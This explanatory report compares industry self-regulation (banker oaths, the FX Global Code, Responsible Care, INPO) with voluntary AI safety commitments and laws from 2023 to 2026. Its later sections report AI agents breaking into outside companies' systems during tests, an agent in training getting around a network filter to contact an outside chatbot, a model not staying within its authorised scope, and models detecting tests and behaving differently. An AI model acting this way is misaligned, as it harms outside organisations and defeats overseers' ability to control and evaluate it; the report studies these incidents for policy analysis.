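The result may not hold for bankers in general. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and its Influence on Dishonesty*, repeated the test with larger samples of bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant effect. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks confident of their staff's honesty may be more willing to take part in such a study, especially after the first one embarrassed the industry. That objection is fair, but it also applies to the original result, which came from a single bank. Culture may well differ between banks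 and countries. If so, reminding employees of their profession would make them less honest only where they associate it with dishonesty.

Weitzel and Kirchler's *The Banker's Oath and Financial Advice* (2023) is closer to the Dutch case because it tested the effect of reminding financial advisers of the oath they had taken. Those who were reminded gave more weight to the client's interests, which is some evidence that the oath can affect conduct.

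The experiment cannot measure the effect of swearing the oath, because every Dutch bank employee must swear it, so there is no comparable unsworn group. It compares advisers who have just thought about their oath with advisers who have not. If those who have just thought about it behave better, a ceremony on someone's first day may have little effect by their second year, and a short reminder before each client meeting might improve conduct more than the disciplinary committee does. But a daily reminder could also lose its effect, which a single session would not reveal.

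### The FX Global Code

The FX Global Code, a written standard for currency traders, has no oath and no penalties of its own. Central banks and market participants published it in 2017, after regulators fined several banks whose traders had shared confidential information about clients' orders. Firms sign a public statement that they will follow the Code's principles, but it creates no legal duties. Rouch notes in *Realising Justice* that regulators tried to secure compliance without the enforcement mechanisms of "hard law".

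British regulators nevertheless gave the Code some legal weight. Trading currencies for immediate delivery is mostly outside the FCA's ordinary rules, but under the senior managers regime the FCA's conduct rules require bank staff to observe "proper standards of market conduct" even in unregulated markets. In 2019 the FCA formally recognised the Code as a description of such standards. A trader who follows it can therefore expect to be meeting this obligation. Departing from it does not automatically break a rule, but he may have to explain why he did so. According to Rouch, the FCA acknowledged in its 2018 policy on industry codes that crowding out was possible, which is a reason not to treat every departure as an offence.

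The number of firms that have signed shows only that signing is easy or that clients expect it. One of the Code's more specific principles is easier to check. In electronic currency trading, some dealers reserve a "last look", a brief moment to reject a client's order at the price they quoted. They might use it to trade ahead of the client, or to reject only the orders on which the price has moved against them. Under the Code, dealers should use last look only to check the price and whether the trade is valid, and since December 2017 they should also not trade on the client's request during that moment.

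This is close to the old norm that a dealer honours the price he quoted over the telephone. A client who keeps time-stamped records of her orders can calculate how long each dealer took to answer and whether he rejected more of them after the price moved in her favour. She can't see what else the dealer was trading at the time, and a single rejection proves nothing, but a pattern would be hard to hide over several thousand orders. If she finds one, she can take her business to another dealer without waiting for the FCA to act.

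## Industry codes in chemicals and nuclear power

People who live beside a chemical plant can't move away as easily as a currency client can change dealers, and they seldom know how well the plant is maintained. The American chemical and nuclear industries both adopted codes of conduct after disasters turned the public against them. Chemical companies assessed themselves and risked almost no penalty if they fell short, while nuclear utilities faced outside inspectors backed by a federal regulator. Comparing the two industries gives some idea of what sanctions add to a written code.

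### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster also made investors more nervous about other chemical companies. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how the shares of other companies with chemical operations moved in the five days after each of 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000. An average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent before Bhopal and by about 1.1 per cent in the five years after it.

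Companies therefore had a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Their main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and required every member to adopt it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten guiding principles and six codes that together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, the later use of products, and relations with neighbours.

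Nearly all of this concerned procedures rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets, as AI companies later did under many of their voluntary commitments.

Once a year the chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association, and nobody from outside had to check it. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly due to competition law, which often prevents rivals from penalising each other.

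Many plants did not even meet the programme's requirement to be open about their policies. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 plants with nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded and that 17 per cent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question.

### Members' pollution

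King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, 130 of which were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

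Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while other companies sped up. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the industry's progress came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

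The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. But that test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

A more serious problem is that companies chose whether to join. Some may have joined because they were struggling to cut their emissions, so their slow progress may have been a reason for membership and not a result of it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a plant's membership that should not directly affect its pollution. For example, regulators might put pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey and so persuade the company to join Responsible Care. Its plant in Louisiana would then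 also become a member, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants studied fell by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

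The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. If the company moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, or spent its whole clean-up budget in New Jersey, pollution in Louisiana would be higher for reasons unrelated to the code. The study also used a second set of influences, including whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, but long-standing members may have differed from the rest in other ways. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size, but only in some of its tests. None of these analyses found that the programme made members' plants cleaner on average, and that result is firmer than the finding of an increase.

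King and Lenox suggest that a code might make pollution worse by making good and bad companies look alike, so that campaigners and customers can't tell which to put pressure on. Regulators may relax as well. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency. The code had therefore reduced *p* in the compliance inequality, the chance that an authority would catch a breach of the law. But members' overall chance of being inspected was no lower, and these were safety inspections, so they don't directly explain the pollution figures.

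### Members' accidents

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again using factors that influence membership but should not directly affect accidents. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent, which implies that the rate fell from about 4.3 to 1.3.

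The true effect was probably smaller. Simply matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching could understate the benefit if the most dangerous plants were the most likely to join. But the larger estimate is also odd, because the estimated reduction in accidents that involved process safety or a violation of the codes was 5.75 per 100 plants, almost twice the reduction for all accidents. If these are a subset of all accidents, either other accidents must have become more common or the estimates are imprecise.

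The benefit also seems to have faded. Li and colleagues (2014) applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Perhaps the programme helped mainly in its early years, or non-members caught up, which a federal process safety standard introduced in 1992 may have helped them do.

The code probably worked better for accidents than for pollution because a company suffers from its own accidents. Barnett and King estimated that an average accident reduced the responsible company's share price by about 1.4 per cent, and that an employee's death reduced it by another 2.6 per cent. Newspapers also reported who was to blame. Pollution mostly harms other people, and although the emissions data were public, King and Lenox had to adjust them for toxicity, plant size and type of product before they could compare companies. The social cost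 *s* was therefore high for an explosion and low for reducing emissions slowly. A code without penalties can still spread useful knowledge among companies that already want to use it.

Responsible Care protected the industry's reputation more clearly than it protected the environment. Barnett and King found that after 1989 an accident at one company had almost no effect on other companies' share prices, because accidents at member companies did less damage to other companies' shares than before. They credit plant open days and prompt information after accidents. Members may also have become safer, which would have given investors less reason to worry. Either way, this success could weaken the programme, because companies that no longer suffer from a rival's accident have less reason to press the rival to improve.

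### Certification from 2005

King and Lenox hoped that outside checks would make Responsible Care effective. In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require them. From 2005 independent auditors had to certify every member's management system, and members had to renew the certificate every three years.

The certificates made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant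 effect. Neither result rules out a modest benefit.

One reason may be that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, not how much it emitted, so a plant could pass every audit while its emissions stayed the same.

The law had also come to require much of what the code did. According to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002. By the time auditors arrived, non-members had to do most of the same things. The certification studies therefore provide little evidence of what outside checks would have achieved in 1990, and none of what a serious penalty would have added, since the association never tried one.

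### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Barnett and King quote its first chairman as saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", meaning that an accident at any American plant would affect all the others.

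INPO sends teams to inspect its members' plants. One of its executives says in an interview that it has about 300 staff and another 60 people on loan from the industry, so experienced operators take part in judging their peers (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). If a team finds a serious gap, it records the gap and its causes in writing, then works with the plant to close it. INPO also collects the same performance data from every plant, which makes it difficult for a poor performer to pass for average.

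The utilities pay for INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. INPO is usually said to grade each plant, share the grades privately with chief executives, and let the industry's mutual insurer consider them when setting premiums. If so, a manager who neglects maintenance can embarrass his chief executive in front of her peers and raise the company's insurance premiums. Outsiders don't see the grades, so the public can't check them, though the secrecy may make inspectors more candid.

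INPO's standards go beyond the law, so a utility can fall short of them without doing anything illegal. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, backs up INPO with its legal powers. Joseph Rees, who published the best-known study of INPO in 1994, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down.

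INPO and the NRC work together more formally on the training of plant staff. An INPO-supported board decides every six years whether to renew the accreditation of each utility's training programmes. Three of the five members deciding each case must come from outside the nuclear utilities, and the NRC checks each year that the process satisfies its own training rule.

### How good is the evidence for INPO?

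Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. American plants have become more reliable since 1979, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Economists could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that stayed out, but practically every American nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time, which left no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Serious accidents are too rare for their frequency to show how much INPO reduced the risk.

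INPO's figures can't settle the question either. The executive in Gallier's interview says that nearly 70 per cent of plants need only the lowest of four levels of monitoring, and that the industry has beaten its targets for reducing serious events every year since 2020, but INPO defines those levels and helps set those targets. He also gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit for the improvement.

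Rees's account is most convincing on how INPO pressured its members, because he could describe what happened when a utility resisted. It is much weaker on how many accidents that pressure prevented. The evidence on Responsible Care, by contrast, includes measured outcomes for thousands of plants but little about what went on inside them.

### What the backstop explains

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
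|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies | Practically all American nuclear utilities |
| Who checked conduct | The company itself, with voluntary peer review from 1996 | INPO staff and operators from other utilities |
| What the code required | Procedures, with targets chosen by each company | Performance above the legal minimum, measured in the same way at every plant |
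| What a poor performer risked | Advice from the association | Criticism from other chief executives and a report to the NRC |

Companies in both industries could suffer for what others did. When the federal government could not identify who had dumped toxic waste, for example, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. But nuclear companies are more exposed to each other's accidents. American law requires every reactor owner to contribute if the damage from one plant's accident exceeds that plant's own insurance, and a bad enough accident might turn the public against reactors altogether. A chemical company with many other products has less to lose if the public turns against one of them.

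A shared risk gives companies a reason to want a code, but each would still prefer to leave compliance to the others. INPO's inspectors could see which utilities complied, and its link to the NRC made it risky for a utility to refuse to improve. King and Lenox therefore proposed that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Often an industry body has information that the regulator lacks, but only the regulator has the power to punish.

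A regulator's existence alone does not make companies follow an industry code. INPO could draw the NRC's attention to a nuclear plant that ignored its advice, and this threat was credible even though INPO seldom had to carry it out, much like the Bank of England's unused power to issue directions. Chemical companies also faced federal agencies that could fine them for breaking the law, but ignoring Responsible Care did not attract more scrutiny from those agencies, and joining it brought members fewer planned inspections.

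The backstop is still only one possible explanation for the contrast. Rees himself noted that nuclear utilities were few and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility could explain how it had fixed a faulty pump without helping a rival take its customers, but a chemical company that shared similar information might well help a competitor. Because the two industries differ in so many ways, we can't tell from comparing them how much each difference matters.

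New reactor companies may test this explanation. Gallier reports that INPO has had little contact with some developers of new reactors, especially very small ones, and that others want non-disclosure agreements before talking, because they compete with each other and have designs to protect. Some are seeking authorisation from the Department of Energy instead of the usual NRC licence, and INPO has not decided its role at those reactors. The established utilities would still share the consequences of an accident there, but they would have less warning and less power to make the operator change its practices.

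## Voluntary AI safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many researchers, including some at the companies that build them, worry that these models could break into computer systems, act against their developers' intentions or help someone make a biological weapon. From 2023 the companies promised to guard against these dangers. Like chemical companies in the early years of Responsible Care, they assessed themselves and faced no formal penalty for falling short.

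### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so they expected from the start that law would follow.

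The British and South Korean governments announced a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which it considered a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

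Anthropic already had such a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of if-then rules. For example, if tests showed that a model could give someone real help in making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

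In a later review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped rivals would copy the framework and legislators would draw on it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's release.

| Commitments | Who wrote them | Who decided what they meant | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | The Biden administration and the companies | Each company | No official body |
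| Seoul, 2024 | The two host governments and the companies | Each company, in its own framework | No official body |
| Company frameworks, from 2023 | Each company | The same company | The same company, sometimes with invited testers |

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to measure whether companies had done what they promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. To score a point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to name such a team and document that it had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their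 colleagues.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did best on items that required little of them.

| Item | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
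| Red-team for every type of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

A report on a model's capabilities also advertises the model. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a government institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the institute access to their models.

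Companies scored lower on protecting model weights than on any of the other seven commitments. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure fits their other results, because 11 companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three items.

These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from adherence in either direction. A company that secured its model weights without saying so publicly scored zero, even though secrecy about security can be prudent and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. But eight companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also acted against it.

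The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Membership may not explain the gap, because some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly use other developers' models, and the forum's members had more models to write about. The study also did not measure what companies did before July 2023, so it can't show whether their promises changed their behaviour.

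### Missed dates

Promises with deadlines are easier to check than vague ones. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft framework ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months and missed that deadline too, as TechCrunch reported in May 2025. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published the safety report some weeks later. Google said the release was "experimental", although the public could already use the model. If a company can choose which releases count, it can keep a promise to report on every release and still publish its reports late.

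Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to the policy's public change log (Anthropic (2026)). Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and tests in one area had not established the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most.

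Few companies in the earlier cases volunteered such small breaches, so the disclosure is a good sign. But Anthropic also decided how serious the lapses were and how to respond. One of its remedies was to double the testing interval to six months. It argued that this would prevent rushed, poor-quality tests, which is plausible, but a bank that missed a reporting deadline could not give itself more time.

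### How the promises changed

Companies could also revise their main promises. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Google DeepMind had described its own safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if other developers adopted them.

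Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. In May 2025, the company first put its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards into effect. That month it also narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, a change it called a minor revision.

A much larger revision came on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's safety goals are now "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets, and the company publishes a risk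 report on its models every three to six months.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change.

- Tests often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
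- Governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but this would have undermined the policy's intent. Such loose definitions would have been creative compliance, which is less honest than retreating openly.

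Critics objected to the retreat itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely instead on arguments it found reasonable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic insider replied that the company had always been free to revise key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. The insider conceded that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of that post wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

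Anthropic's main argument resembles the case for a rule that binds every bank. A careful developer that stops while others continue loses customers and influence, and the most dangerous models may be built just as soon. But this was equally true when Anthropic made its pledge to pause in 2023. Such a pledge matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and if the company may withdraw it then, outsiders had little reason to rely on it.

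An AI company can also escape a commitment by amending it, an option the compliance inequality omits. Banks that disliked the LIBOR rules could leave the panel, but they could not rewrite the rules and stay. An AI company can lower its own standard before breaching it, so a record without breaches is weak evidence of adherence. The amendment can then harm only the company's reputation, and only if enough people notice and care.

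A later amendment, version 3.1 in April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit. By contrast, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, ask for outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### Restraint in August and September 2026

Anthropic did pause some of its work within six months of dropping its pledge. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached outside organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks.

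According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused the same kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It still began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

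The companies' written promises only partly explain their restraint. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reached its "Critical" level. In August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, so its first pause was partly due to its own policy. Anthropic's policy no longer required a pause, so the company showed more restraint than it had committed to in writing.

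Conscience probably played some part in the pauses. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in September after researchers had left the company and warned about existential dangers. Employees who resign on grounds of conscience and explain why can also damage the company's reputation. But executives had known about these dangers for years, and they paused only after their own models had broken into real systems, when customers, journalists and officials were all paying attention.

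An AI company that lets its agents attack others resembles a chemical company after an explosion, because everyone knows who is responsible and customers may doubt that the product is safe. This seems the best single explanation for the pauses, although a conscientious executive would also have taken the July incidents seriously. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most interesting case because its faults appeared in internal tests, without outsiders having to find them first. But a model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, and releasing it would soon have exposed the problem.

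The prospect of regulation gave the companies another reason to be careful. In September a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general urged Congress to act, and California's governor signed two AI safety bills, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But President Trump opposed slowing AI development, so the companies had more to fear from the states than from Washington. It is hard to tell from the pauses which of these motives drove the companies. A long, costly pause when there was little outside pressure would be better evidence that they acted from conscience.

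### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Embedded evaluators could watch training and ask staff what had gone wrong, whereas outside testers had usually seen only a finished model.

The pledges left the details open. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic then became more flexible. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI announced four assessors a month later. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those at OpenAI of Apollo Research, a nonprofit-style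 evaluator that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Freely with approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
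| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. The right matters because it lets readers distinguish a search that found no problems from one that was incomplete.

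Under OpenAI's other arrangements, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

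Employees' willingness to talk may matter as much as formal access. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, interviews will yield less information than the written terms suggest.

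Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A security specialist in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that big banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier developer. The difference in authority matters more. A bank can't remove its examiners, who work for an agency that can order it to change. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and can do no more than publish its findings.

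Financial ties between developers and evaluators are another difficulty. Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

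Even an independent evaluator with full access may miss something, because recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it (Rost 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Bank examiners do not have this problem, since inspecting a loan book does not change it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control:

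- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It also does not specify who the auditors are or what they must test. The certificates that chemical companies needed from 2005 had a similar weakness, because auditors checked management systems rather than emissions. AI auditors, by contrast, are supposed to check whether a company's controls work, but the company still designs those controls.

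The Accord also gave companies an easier promise to keep. OpenAI signed it seventeen days after Altman made a more demanding pledge, and it asks for an outside evaluator but does not specify employee-like access. OpenAI presented its four assessors as support for its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets the Accord but falls short of the pledge. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, so it may still grow to match the pledge.

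Not all of the government's expectations are public. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. After a White House meeting with the large developers in August, the administration kept the resulting framework private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A coalition called for its release, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders can't hold a company to a standard they haven't read, so secrecy removes much of the reputational pressure that a voluntary system depends on.

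On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then. Anyone can check whether a company hired its auditor on time,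 but the auditor may start work a month before the company is due to set the standards for the controls under review.

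## Laws that make AI safety frameworks binding

By the time the companies signed the White House Accord, which has no penalties, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws that impose fines for breaking AI safety promises. These laws all rely heavily on documents that the developers write themselves.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first of the three state laws, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required outside safety audits and an emergency "kill switch", and made developers more clearly liable for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Jackson's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (2025) reports that Newsom objected mainly because the bill covered all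 large models regardless of their risk. He then appointed experts, who reported that developers do not always volunteer information about their testing and security. SB 53 builds on their advice. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its approach "very light-touch".

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

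The law is about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

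| Duty | Large frontier developers | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write, publish and comply with one, and review it every year | None |
| Report on each new model, by its release | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | Basic facts |
| Risks from using models inside the company | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | None |
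| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | No such claims about catastrophic risk |

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so one that hides an incident breaks the law without risking this fine.

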